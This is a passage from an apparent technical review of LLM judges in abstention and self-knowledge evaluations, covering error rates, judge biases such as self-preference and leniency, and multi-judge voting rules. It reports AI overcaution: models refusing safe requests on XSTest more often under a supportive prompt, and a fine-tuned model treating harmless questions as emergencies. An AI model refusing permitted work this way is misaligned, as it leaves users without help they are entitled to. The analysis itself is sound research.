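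In this sample, the program understated restraint by 13.9 percentage points and missed 23% of the replies that people had labelled as restrained. The published figures are consistent with people labelling about 370 replies as restrained, and the program missing 85 of these and wrongly flagging only 7 others. That would give it a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of about 96%, close to GPT-4o's 77% and 98% in *AbstentionBench*.

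The program's kappa was 0.667, while GPT-4o's was about 0.77, calculated from the counts above. Most of the gap comes from the different mix of labels. At the same error rates, the program's kappa would have been about 0.76 if 40% of the replies had been restrained, as in the *AbstentionBench* test set.

This is a reason not to assume that a model judge will be better than the rules at separating restraint from substantive answers. It doesn't show that the rules are as good as GPT-4o, because the two studies used different replies and definitions. A judge seems more likely to help with hedges, where the rules did badly and people did well.

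The program also understated restraint by 11.6 points less for the four Claude models than for the others. Together with the overall average, this implies that it understated restraint by about 6 points for the Claude models and 17 points for the rest.

That difference is too small to explain Claude's lead. The program gave the Claude models restraint scores of 74% to 86%, while the other ten models averaged 41%. But an error of this size could easily reverse a closer ranking. The result is tentative, since Şenol and colleagues looked for the difference after seeing the data and compared only 14 models.

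The overall ranking held up fairly well when they recalculated the quotient for the sample with human labels. The same four models came first, though in a different order, and no model moved more than three places. With only 40 labelled replies per model, this is modest evidence that the ranking is sound, and it doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

Even with correct labels, the restraint score would credit the model for its reply about patchy records, because any hedge counts as restraint. In that reply, the model invented an opening date for an institute that doesn't exist. Evaluators who want to penalise such replies need to record whether a hedged reply still accepts a false premise.

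### Cut-off replies and stated confidence

A detector can also go wrong when a reply is incomplete. In Şenol and colleagues' study, about a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers stopped mid-sentence because of a provider fault, although the service reported success. The program treated the fragments as substantive answers, which put the model last of 15. It would have ranked sixth under an interpretation the fragments support. The researchers therefore left the model out of the main analysis.

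A model judge could misgrade a reply that was cut off. If a reply stops after "The Verrin Institute for Tidal Chronometry was", the next words could have been "founded in 1962" or "not in any source I know". Evaluators should check for incomplete replies before grading and either exclude them or request them again.

Asking the tested model for a number does not reliably avoid the problem of interpreting its words. Şenol and colleagues asked each of 14 models to state its confidence from 0 to 100 in a separate turn, and told it to report 0 if it hadn't given a substantive answer. The share of abstentions followed by a 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6% across the models.

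Some models stated high confidence after abstaining, perhaps because they were reporting confidence in the decision to abstain. A program that relied on these numbers would misclassify many abstentions as confident answers. Şenol and colleagues use stated confidence only for replies that a program has labelled as unqualified answers, so they still need to recognise abstentions and hedges first.

### Abstentions and safety refusals

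A judge may recognise that a model declined to answer but misunderstand why. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the model replies "I can't help with that." The model may know the answer but have mistaken a sensible safety question for a harmful request. If the judge labels the reply an abstention, the evaluation counts excessive caution as an admission of ignorance.

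Kirichenko and colleagues try to avoid this confusion by leaving out a set of safety questions from one of their sources, since they want to test how models handle uncertainty. However, their judge's prompt gives "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" as an example of an appropriate abstention when a question has a false premise. That may cause few problems in their benchmark, but the same prompt would count safety refusals as appropriate abstentions if evaluators used it on questions that sound dangerous.

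*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this error could be. The researchers wrote a system prompt to make safety refusals more supportive, for example by responding to the user's distress and suggesting sources of help. They then tested Qwen3.5-27B on XSTest, which includes 250 safe requests that look unsafe and 200 that are unsafe.

The model wholly or partly refused 13.2% of the safe requests without a system prompt and 24.0% with the new prompt. Its refusals of unsafe requests also rose, from 59.0% to 78.5%. If a judge had labelled all these refusals as abstentions, the prompt would have appeared to make the model admit ignorance more often, when it had made the model more cautious about harm.

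A judge for a self-knowledge evaluation needs separate labels for abstentions and safety refusals, and a third for replies that give no reason, such as "I can't help with that". The question can provide a clue, but a judge that infers the reason from the question alone may assume that the model responded appropriately. Evaluators could ask the model why it declined, though its explanation might not be accurate.

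Partial refusals create the same difficulty as hedges. A model might decline to give the quantities for a dangerous mixture but still name the ingredients. In their XSTest results, Barmina and colleagues count partial and full refusals together. This is a reasonable way to measure caution, but the combined rate doesn't show how much unsafe help the replies contain.

### Recognising a refusal and rating its quality

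Barmina and colleagues have their judge assess whether a model refused separately from how well it refused. The judge gives yes-or-no answers on whether the model refused and whether it suggested outside help, then rates the reply's psychological grounding and relevance from 1 to 5. The table shows average results on 500 requests about subjects such as self-harm, drugs and violence.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Refused | Psychological grounding (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) | Overall score |
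|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 90.6% | 3.38 | 3.90 | 71.9 |
| Supportive prompt | 96.0% | 4.56 | 4.52 | 92.0 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary prompt | 100.0% | 3.86 | 3.37 | 82.7 |

The fine-tuned model refused most often, so a judge that only recognised refusals would have ranked it first, but it had the lowest relevance score. Barmina and colleagues read its low-scoring replies and found that it often used a general crisis template that didn't fit the user's situation, and sometimes treated harmless questions as emergencies.

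To choose a judge, Barmina and colleagues had two people rate 50 replies and compared the ratings with those of three large open-weight models. The best match was Qwen 3.5 397B, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.61. Both figures combine yes-or-no answers with ratings, so they don't show how well the judge recognised refusals. Agreement may well be lower on psychological grounding, which the researchers call "inherently subjective", than on whether the model refused, but the overall kappas can't confirm this.

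The sample is also a weak test of whether the judge notices when a model fails to refuse. Half of the 50 replies came from the ordinary prompt and half from the supportive one. At the refusal rates in the table, only about three of the 50 would not be refusals, so even very high agreement on that criterion would be little evidence that the judge can recognise help the model should have withheld.

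Abstentions also vary in usefulness. "I don't know" and "I can find no record of that institute, but you may mean the Scripps Institution" are both abstentions from the Verrin question, but the second is more useful. If a single rating covers both recognition and usefulness, the judge may score the short reply low even though the model admitted its ignorance. Evaluators can avoid this by basing the self-knowledge score on the abstention label alone and reporting any usefulness rating separately.

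## Systematic biases of a single judge

A judge is biased when its errors depend on something other than the property it should be grading, such as who wrote the reply, how confident the reply sounds or how the evaluator worded the instructions. For example, a biased judge might accept a hedge from one company's models and reject the same hedge from another's. Bias is different from inconsistency, where a judge labels the same reply "abstained" on one run and "answered" on the next. Repeating the grading reduces random error, but a biased judge will tend to make the same mistake every time.

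In much of the research on judge bias, the judge compares two responses. The table shows which known biases can also affect labels for single responses.

| Source of error | What the judge might do | Can it affect a single-response label? |
|---|---|---|
| Order | favour whichever response comes first | no |
| Length | treat a long reply as a careful one | yes |
| Leniency | accept almost any qualification as "sufficient" | yes |
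| Tone | believe a date because the reply sounds sure of it | yes |
| Self-preference | pass a weak hedge from its own family only | yes |
| Prompt wording | change its label when the instructions change slightly | yes |
| Choice of scale | score a reply above the pass mark on one scale and below it on another | yes, if evaluators turn scores into labels |

The order of replies can again affect grades if evaluators put several replies in one prompt to save money. Reply length may matter less than it once did, since Norman and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on pairwise verdicts.

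### Leniency and tone

A lenient judge gives the favourable label too readily, whichever model wrote the reply. Overall accuracy can hide this. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present software for testing judges, published by RAND, a non-profit research institution. They edited records of AI agents working through multi-step tasks so that 16 broke the grading rules and 16 met them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded 26 of the 32 correctly, but Opus wrongly passed five records and wrongly failed one, while Gemini wrongly passed two and wrongly failed four. The samples are too small to show that Opus is generally the more lenient judge.

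If a lenient judge raises every model's score equally, the ranking may still be correct even though the scores are too high. However, models differ in how many borderline replies they write. On questions about invented names, a model that often hedges gains more from a lenient judge than one that clearly abstains or clearly answers.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for confident wording, even when the content is wrong, among the known biases of judges, but it doesn't measure the effect. A judge should ignore confidence when grading factual accuracy, but it has to consider confidence when grading hedging, and may then mistake a cautious manner for an abstention. Evaluators can test for both errors by rewriting the same claim in a confident and a tentative voice. The accuracy label should stay the same, and neither version should count as an abstention if both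 give the invented date.

### Recognising and favouring one's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. They then gave each model its own summary beside one from another source and, in separate prompts, had it pick the better summary and the one it had written. They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

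GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. All three models tested favoured their own summaries. The pairwise test had no human ratings of quality, so the evidence for this came from adding up the models' preferences. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.70, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's with 0.45. If both judged quality in the same way, the two figures would add up to 1. They add up to 1.15, so at least one model favours itself, but we can't tell which from the total.

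Panickssery and colleagues next trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both exceeded 90% accuracy. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. This fits the idea that recognition causes self-preference, but the researchers acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it. The training also made the models more confident in pairwise choices generally, which could have increased both measures.

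In another test, each summary was labelled with its author's name, and then the labels were swapped. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary carried their own name. The labels made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

The effects were weaker when models received one summary at a time, as judges in self-knowledge evaluations usually do. Self-recognition became less accurate, and GPT-4 rarely identified any summary as its own, even those it had written. Ratings from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still showed signs of self-preference, while Llama 2 rated summaries from every source similarly.

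### Familiar text or better answers

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, and one possible reason is that the text is familiar. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites work by Stureborg and colleagues in which judges gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should also favour similar text by other writers.

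Later results suggest that familiarity is at most part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. That study compared answers in different languages, so its evidence about self-preference is indirect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested self-preference more directly by having judges score selections that they or other models had made, which removed differences in writing style. The judges gave their own selections higher scores, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. Familiarity also can't explain why labels naming the author still changed the scores of identical material.

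A strong model may also give its own answers high marks because they really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by subtracting a trusted "gold" judgement from the judge's score for its own response and counting only the excess as bias.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks where a program can determine the right verdict. One benchmark, IFEval, has instructions such as "no commas", and another, LiveCodeBench, checks computer code against tests. The judge read each output and decided whether it met each criterion, which is close to labelling single responses in a self-knowledge evaluation. For judge $J$ and tested model $G$, the overestimation rate is

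$$O(J,G) = \frac{\text{failed criteria that } J \text{ marks as met}}{\text{all criteria that } G \text{ fails}}$$

The self-preference ratio is the rate at which a judge passes its own failed outputs, $O(J,J)$, divided by its average rate for models from other families. A judge that passes 40% of every model's failures is very lenient but has a ratio of 1. A judge that passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other families' has a ratio of 1.5. The table gives the ratios for five of the 12 judges, with 95% intervals.

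| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |

Better answers can't explain ratios above 1, because the calculation includes only criteria that the output failed. The results vary a lot, though, and on IFEval the ratio was significantly above 1 for only two of the 12 judges. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench even though it was the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A ratio can be this high partly because the judge makes very few errors on other models' outputs. For example, a judge that passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would also have a ratio of 20.

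Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was much weaker when judges graded responses against criteria than when they compared pairs of responses, which is some reassurance for self-knowledge evaluations. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference still shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication were more affected than those about accuracy. Because a program can't check HealthBench grades, the study used the majority vote of five judges as the reference.

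### When the judge shares the mistake

Some of what looks like self-preference may be a mistake the model makes both when tested and when judging. For example, a model may have wrongly learned that the Scripps Institution opened in 1912. It gives that date when tested, and when it judges the reply without a reference answer, it marks the date correct because it matches what it learned. It would also accept 1912 from any other model, so it isn't favouring its own text. But its own replies contain this error more often than other models' replies do, so its score benefits more.

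A judge that shares a model's false beliefs can greatly overstate its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, 15 because it has learned something false and 5 through random slips. If it graded its own answers, it might catch the 5 slips but pass the other 15, and its published accuracy would be 95% instead of 80%. An unrelated judge that shared the false beliefs behind only 3 of those errors, and otherwise graded correctly, would report 83%.

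Shared mistakes may also explain part of GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench. When GPT-5 judges its own failed code only by reading it, it may misunderstand the problem in the same way it did when writing the code. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after controlling for item difficulty and judge quality, so shared mistakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Evaluators can tell shared mistakes from self-preference by putting the same false claim into replies from several models. If the judge accepts the claim from every model, it probably makes the same mistake itself, but if it accepts the claim only in its own model family's wording, it is showing self-preference. Giving the judge a correct reference answer prevents most shared mistakes if the judge follows it.

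### Comparing errors across model families

To detect family bias, evaluators can have people grade a sample from each family and compare the judge's errors:

$$\text{family bias} = (\bar{J}_{\text{own}} - \bar{H}_{\text{own}}) - (\bar{J}_{\text{other}} - \bar{H}_{\text{other}})$$

Here $\bar{J}$ is the judge's average score and $\bar{H}$ is the average human score for the same responses. Subtracting the human score accounts for real differences in quality, and subtracting the second bracket removes leniency that applies to both families. For labels, the scores can be 1 for "appropriate" and 0 for "inappropriate". The method assumes that the human graders aren't biased towards one family, so they shouldn't know which model wrote each response.

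In the main study of *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people were asked to work with a GPT or Claude model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 graded the results from 1 to 5. Three people also rated 54 submissions for each task without knowing which model had helped produce them.

| Model family | GPT-5's mean score | Human mean score | Published difference |
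|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 |
| Claude | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.15 |

GPT-5 graded both families too generously, and its own by 0.18 points more. It put the GPT submissions 0.29 points ahead, while the human raters put them 0.12 ahead. The extra generosity was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that is weak evidence that there was no bias, since a 95% interval consistent with that p-value would run from about zero to almost 0.4 points.

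GPT-5's scores also correlated with the human ratings at 0.483 for Claude submissions but only 0.179 for GPT submissions. Morabito and colleagues advise treating their performance results as more reliable for Claude. However, the published p-values fit a sample of 27 submissions per family, and a difference this large between two correlations could easily arise by chance in samples that small. The human raters didn't agree closely with each other either, with an average correlation of 0.298. Raters should agree more closely in a self-knowledge evaluation, because people agree more about whether a reply abstained than about whether an acronym is funny.

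Without human labels, evaluators can compare the judge with another judge. DeShong and colleagues measured how much higher each judge scored one model family than another, then compared that gap with a control judge's. They also checked whether each judge favoured models trained on text from its own family. They flagged no judge on either test. But if the control judge has the same bias, the comparison will not reveal it.

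*Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a crossed design in which every judge grades the same responses and no judge grades its own. This lets researchers study a judge's preference for related models separately from its preference for itself. Related models can be hard to identify, because a developer may have trained its model on another company's model outputs without disclosing it.

### Rewording, repetition and scales

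A judge's label can also change when the quality of the response stays the same. Dev and colleagues' software tests for this by altering a response's layout, wording or length while keeping its meaning. It also reverses the meaning of some responses to check that the judge changes its label when it should. They tested four judges on four benchmarks, with 10 responses per test on three of the benchmarks and 16 on the fourth.

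Changes in layout, such as extra spaces and blank lines, generally made judges less reliable than paraphrasing did. Judges were also more reliable on two safety benchmarks with mostly yes-or-no labels than on student essays scored from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on paraphrased essays, matching the expected score on only 4 of 10. The benchmarks also differed in subject, and a one-point error on an essay counted as a failure, so these results don't show that yes-or-no labels are always more stable. Across all the essay tests, the judges' average error was less than half a point.

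In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated identical comparisons 50 times on 29 tasks, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that task. The instability was concentrated in coding, writing and reasoning, and the rates for factual questions were below 5%. Setting the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts at temperature zero also varied, on 10 of 50 items over ten identical runs, although the overall winner was the same every time.

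These tests compared pairs of responses, and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, which makes changes more likely. Scores for single responses also varied between runs. With typical variation, one score on a scale of 1 to 10 had a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. This instability would probably also affect yes-or-no labels for borderline replies, such as the Bergen hedge.

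Yagubyan also tested two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may have been random, since the majority of 20 runs can change even with the same prompt when the responses are closely matched. Evaluators should also distinguish rewording that keeps the standard from rewording that changes it. For example, replacing "without sufficient caveats" with "without any caveats" would rightly change many labels.

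The scoring range can matter too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. They compared the average human and model scores using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores match perfectly.

| Scale | All items | TruthfulQA items |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.565 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.404 |
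| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.476 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but the differences were modest. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, is the closest of the six benchmarks to factual grading, and agreement on it was weak on every scale. The study used only 25 items from each benchmark, so the order of the scales on TruthfulQA is uncertain. It also allowed fractions on every scale, so it tested the range of numbers rather than the number of available labels, and can't show whether evaluators should use two labels or four.

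### What each remedy removes

The usual remedies reduce different errors, and none of them removes every kind.

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the author's name | changes caused by the name | recognition from style, shared mistakes, leniency |
| Excluding the judge's own family | self-preference and some shared mistakes | leniency, preference for related models, mistakes common to several families |
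| Stricter criteria | disagreement about what counts as a hedge or abstention | self-preference, shared mistakes |
| Repeated runs | random changes in labels | every consistent bias |

Hiding model names is easy, but most judges in self-knowledge evaluations probably don't see them anyway. Removing phrases in which a reply names its own model or developer is still worthwhile, but a judge may recognize its own writing by style, since GPT-4 could often identify its own summaries without labels.

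Excluding the judge's own family makes scores harder to compare if different judges then grade different models. Suppose a GPT judge gives scores 5 points higher than a Claude judge for the same replies. If the GPT judge grades the Claude models and the Claude judge grades the GPT models, two equally good models will appear 5 points apart. Evaluators can estimate the difference between the judges by having both grade the same replies from a third family.

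Stricter criteria leave a judge less room for leniency. For example, a rule might say that a reply giving a date for an invented institute never counts as an abstention. But Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference in their tests, even when a program could check every criterion.

Taking the majority label from repeated runs can make a biased judge more consistently wrong. If a judge mislabels the Bergen reply 70% of the time and each run is independent, the majority of 11 runs will be wrong about 92% of the time. In Yagubyan's data, 11 runs were enough to match the judge's own 50-run majority with 95% probability on average, but that majority could also be wrong. Recording how often each label appeared and sending the divided cases to a person is more useful than keeping only the majority label.

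## Panels of several judges

Running a biased judge again mostly repeats its mistakes, so evaluators often add different judges instead. A panel combines the labels of several judges by a fixed rule. The usual reference is *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024), which proposed juries of smaller models from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites it for the finding that such juries can reduce bias, and lists lower cost as one reason to choose smaller judges. How much a panel helps depends on the combining rule and on whether its members make different mistakes.

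### Rules for combining labels

Suppose each judge either passes or fails a response. A false pass is an inappropriate response that the panel accepts, such as one that invents a founding date for the Verrin Institute. A false failure is an appropriate response that the panel rejects. The table shows how four rules perform with five judges, assuming that each judge passes 20% of inappropriate responses and fails 5% of appropriate ones, and that their errors are independent.

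| Rule | How it works | Bad responses passed | Good responses failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | no combining | 20% | 5% |
| Majority | three of five must pass the response | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Minority veto | two objections are enough to fail it | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Unanimity | all five must pass it | 0.03% | 22.6% |
| Average | the score is the share of judges that pass it | 20% of the credit, on average | 5% of the credit lost, on average |

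Majority voting reduces both false passes and false failures. A minority veto removes more false passes but allows more false failures, and requiring every judge to vote for a pass has the strongest effect in both directions. In a panel of three, a minority is one judge, so a minority veto is the same as requiring unanimity. The two rules differ only in larger panels.

Averaging several judges' scores makes the result less erratic but does not change the judges' average error. If one of BullshitBench v2's three judges scored every response 9 points too high and the others were accurate, the published score would be 3 points too high.

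Evaluators also need to decide which label the voting rule should favor. In *AbstentionBench*, the larger judges missed about a quarter of the abstentions. If three such judges made independent errors and all had to agree before a reply counted as an abstention, the panel would find only 42% of them. A majority rule would find 84%, and a one-vote rule would find 98% but would also include every judge's false alarms.

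### The argument for a majority

Condorcet made the case for majority voting in 1785, for human juries. For judges of equal accuracy, the argument is as follows.

1. Each judge is more likely to be right than wrong.
2. The judges' errors are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.
3. A majority is therefore right more often than any one of the judges.

With two labels and three judges who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

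$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

Any two of these judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, of items.

Now suppose all three judges make the same mistake on 6% of items, perhaps because they learned the same false date for the Scripps Institution. Each judge is still right on 90% of all items, so it must be right on 0.90/0.94, or 95.7%, of the remaining ones. If errors on those remaining items are independent, the majority is right on 99.5% of them, which is 93.5% of all items.

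| | Independent errors | Same error on 6% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement between two judges | 82% | 92.3% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| Items with a unanimous verdict | 73% | 88.5% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.1% | 6.8% |

The judges on the panel with the blind spot agree more but are less accurate, so an evaluator who saw only the agreement figures would choose the wrong panel. High agreement between judges is evidence of accuracy only if there is some other reason to think their errors are independent.

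Low agreement is more informative, because two judges who give different labels can't both be right. If two judges agree on a share $A$ of items, their average accuracy is at most $(1+A)/2$. For example, if they agree on 82% of items, their average accuracy is at most 91%, whatever the true labels are.

A blind spot also weakens the common practice of sending only split verdicts to a person. If the judges' errors were independent, a person who resolved every split correctly would raise accuracy from 97.2% to 99.9%. In the panel with the blind spot, the same work would raise accuracy only from 93.5% to 94.0%, because nearly all of that panel's mistakes are unanimous. People should therefore also check a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

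Even when judges' errors are independent, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best judge on the panel. If one judge is right 95% of the time and the other two are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.4% of the time, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvote the stronger one when it is right.

### When most judges are too generous

The first premise can fail even if every judge has high overall accuracy. Researchers at the National University of Singapore studied 14 models as validators of other models' output and found that the validators tended to approve wrong output. A judge like this may be right most of the time simply because most of the output it sees is good.

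For example, suppose 90% of responses are good, and each of five judges fails 2% of the good ones but passes 60% of the bad ones. Each judge is right 92.2% of the time overall, but wrong about bad responses more often than right. A majority vote therefore makes more mistakes on bad responses than a single judge does, passing 68% of them if the judges' errors are independent. Overall accuracy still rises slightly, to 93.2%, because the majority almost never fails a good response.

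A minority veto suits this situation better. If two objections are enough to fail a response, the panel passes 34% of the bad ones and fails only 0.4% of the good ones. But the right number of objections depends on how generous the judges are, and evaluators can't learn that from the votes alone. They need responses that people have labelled, including enough bad ones to measure false passes. A veto would be a poor choice for judges that are too strict, like the ones that rejected answers people accepted in the legal test described earlier.

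### Whether judges' errors are independent

Several studies suggest that judges from different companies often make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike* (2025) that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. If so, using stronger models on a panel would make each judge more accurate but could also make the judges' errors more alike.

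Rao and Callison-Burch tested independence with five judges of two kinds. Three were language models given written instructions (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five graded the same 5,003 items, each a response paired with one criterion. The items came from nine human-labelled datasets, seven of which mostly used ordered rating levels.

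On all seven of those sets, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The gap was widest on HelpSteer2, a collection of assistant replies, where the average weighted kappa was 0.66 among Jev and the three language models and 0.31 between those judges and the human labels. Noisy human labels could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that the judges shared errors.

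For a more direct test, the researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets, 84 in total, and looked at how the three language models had judged the same items. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the expected share would have been 50.3%. The researchers based that figure on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label, so it accounts for general habits such as rating everything too low.

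Some of those 84 errors may not be errors. On the six sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items on which the raters disagreed. Confident errors are also an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors, repeats exceeded the baseline by 19 to 34 percentage points on six sets and by 9 on the seventh, so the errors were still far from independent.

The Decider gave similar but weaker results. The language models repeated 86.5% of its confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. But on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, they repeated its confident errors no more often than expected.

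The study cannot establish why the judges erred together, but shared training is one of the possible causes it suggests. The Decider's training code uses an OpenAI model closely related to Luna to label artificial examples. The two judges may therefore have learned partly from the same source, even though they have different owners.

Another possible cause is that all the judges read the same criteria, which may have left out conventions that the human raters followed. This is a particular risk in self-knowledge evaluations. If three judges are given Jung and Gonen's instruction about "sufficient caveats", they may all accept the Bergen hedge for the same reason. If they are all given 1982 as the only date for Canada's break from the British Empire, they will probably all reject 1867. Adding a fourth judge with the same prompt won't help in either case.

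Rao and Callison-Burch also combined the judges into a jury that took the median verdict. The jury was not reliably more accurate than the best single judge in any of their set-ups. On ELLIPSE, for example, Gemini matched the human level on 29.8% of items, about twice the rate of Luna (14.1%) and DeepSeek (15.0%), so the two weaker judges would often have outvoted it.

That comparison puts the panel at a disadvantage, because the researchers used human labels to identify the best judge. Without those labels, an evaluator might have picked Luna for the essays. A panel gives some protection against choosing a bad judge, even if it rarely beats the best one. The study also looked at ratings on criteria such as fluency or helpfulness, and judges may share fewer errors when they only have to decide whether a reply abstains.

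Evaluators can test whether judges make the same mistakes on their own material by using a sample that people have labelled. Two independent judges with 90% accuracy should both be wrong on about 1% of items, or 3 in a sample of 300. With the blind spot from the earlier example, both would be wrong on 18 or 19. A rate somewhat above 1% is likely even if the judges have nothing in common, because hard items mislead every judge more often. The panel loses accuracy whatever the cause.

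Some evaluators use a second judge only when the first is unsure, which costs less than having every judge grade everything. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such a cascade, with a decision model first and a language model as the fallback. On most of the nine sets, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half its cost. But it added little accuracy. With the cheaper fallbacks, the largest gain over the best single judge was 2.7 points, even with the cut-off for "unsure" tuned to the test items. The cascade keeps the first judge's confident errors, and the fallback would have repeated most of them anyway.

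### Panels in use

*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 11 models answered questions better or worse when given documents from a search. For short factual questions, a program first looked for the reference answer in the response. If it wasn't there, a panel of models from the three largest closed providers (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) voted on whether the response meant the same thing as the reference. This saves work, but if the reference was 1903, a reply such as "It was 1912, not 1903" would count as correct without reaching the judges.

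The judges' agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 over 610,500 responses.

| Pair of judges | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.6% | 0.887 |
| GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.6% | 0.807 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 0.797 |

With three judges and two labels, every split leaves exactly one judge outvoted, so the pairwise rates, unlike the average, show how often each judge was alone. These rates imply that the panel was unanimous on about 88% of responses. Claude Haiku was outvoted on 7%, Gemini on 3% and GPT-5-mini on 2.5%. Haiku's vote could change the result only when the other two disagreed, which was on 5.4% of responses. The panel's verdicts were therefore close to what GPT-5-mini and Gemini would have given without Haiku.

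We can't tell from this whether Haiku was the worst judge or the best, because Cao and colleagues didn't compare the judges with people. They treat agreement as "a proxy measure of LLM judge quality", which works only if the judges don't share errors. The kappa may also overstate how well the judges agreed on the responses that the program left to them. The figure of 610,500 is exactly the number of responses that 11 models would give to 1,500 questions in 37 set-ups (one without documents, and 36 combinations of search method, document order and number of documents), so it seems to include responses that the program had already accepted.

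All three judges were also among the tested models. The majority rule limits the effect of self-preference, since a judge's own answer needs at least one vote from another judge to be accepted.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* shows that judges can agree with each other more often than with a person. It used GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 4 models to grade GPT-4o-mini's responses. The judges agreed with each other on whether a response abstained 92.3% of the time on average, the same figure as for the panel with the blind spot. But when a person labelled 100 responses to unanswerable questions, GPT-4o-mini's grades matched 84 of the labels.

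The two percentages come from different samples, and a single annotator can make mistakes, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, the agreement figure alone would have made the grading look better than the human check did. Two of the judges also came from the same model family, so the panel was less varied than one drawn from three companies.

In 10 of the 16 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini marked an abstention where the person didn't, and in the other 6 it missed one. That would raise the abstention score on these questions by 4 points. The paper calls this bias conservative and says it doesn't favour any particular model. But abstaining was the right response to all 100 questions, so the extra abstentions make the tested model look better than it was. GPT-4o-mini also wrote every response in the check, so the check doesn't test whether other models would benefit equally. The published results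 use GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, and the other two judges were used only to check it.

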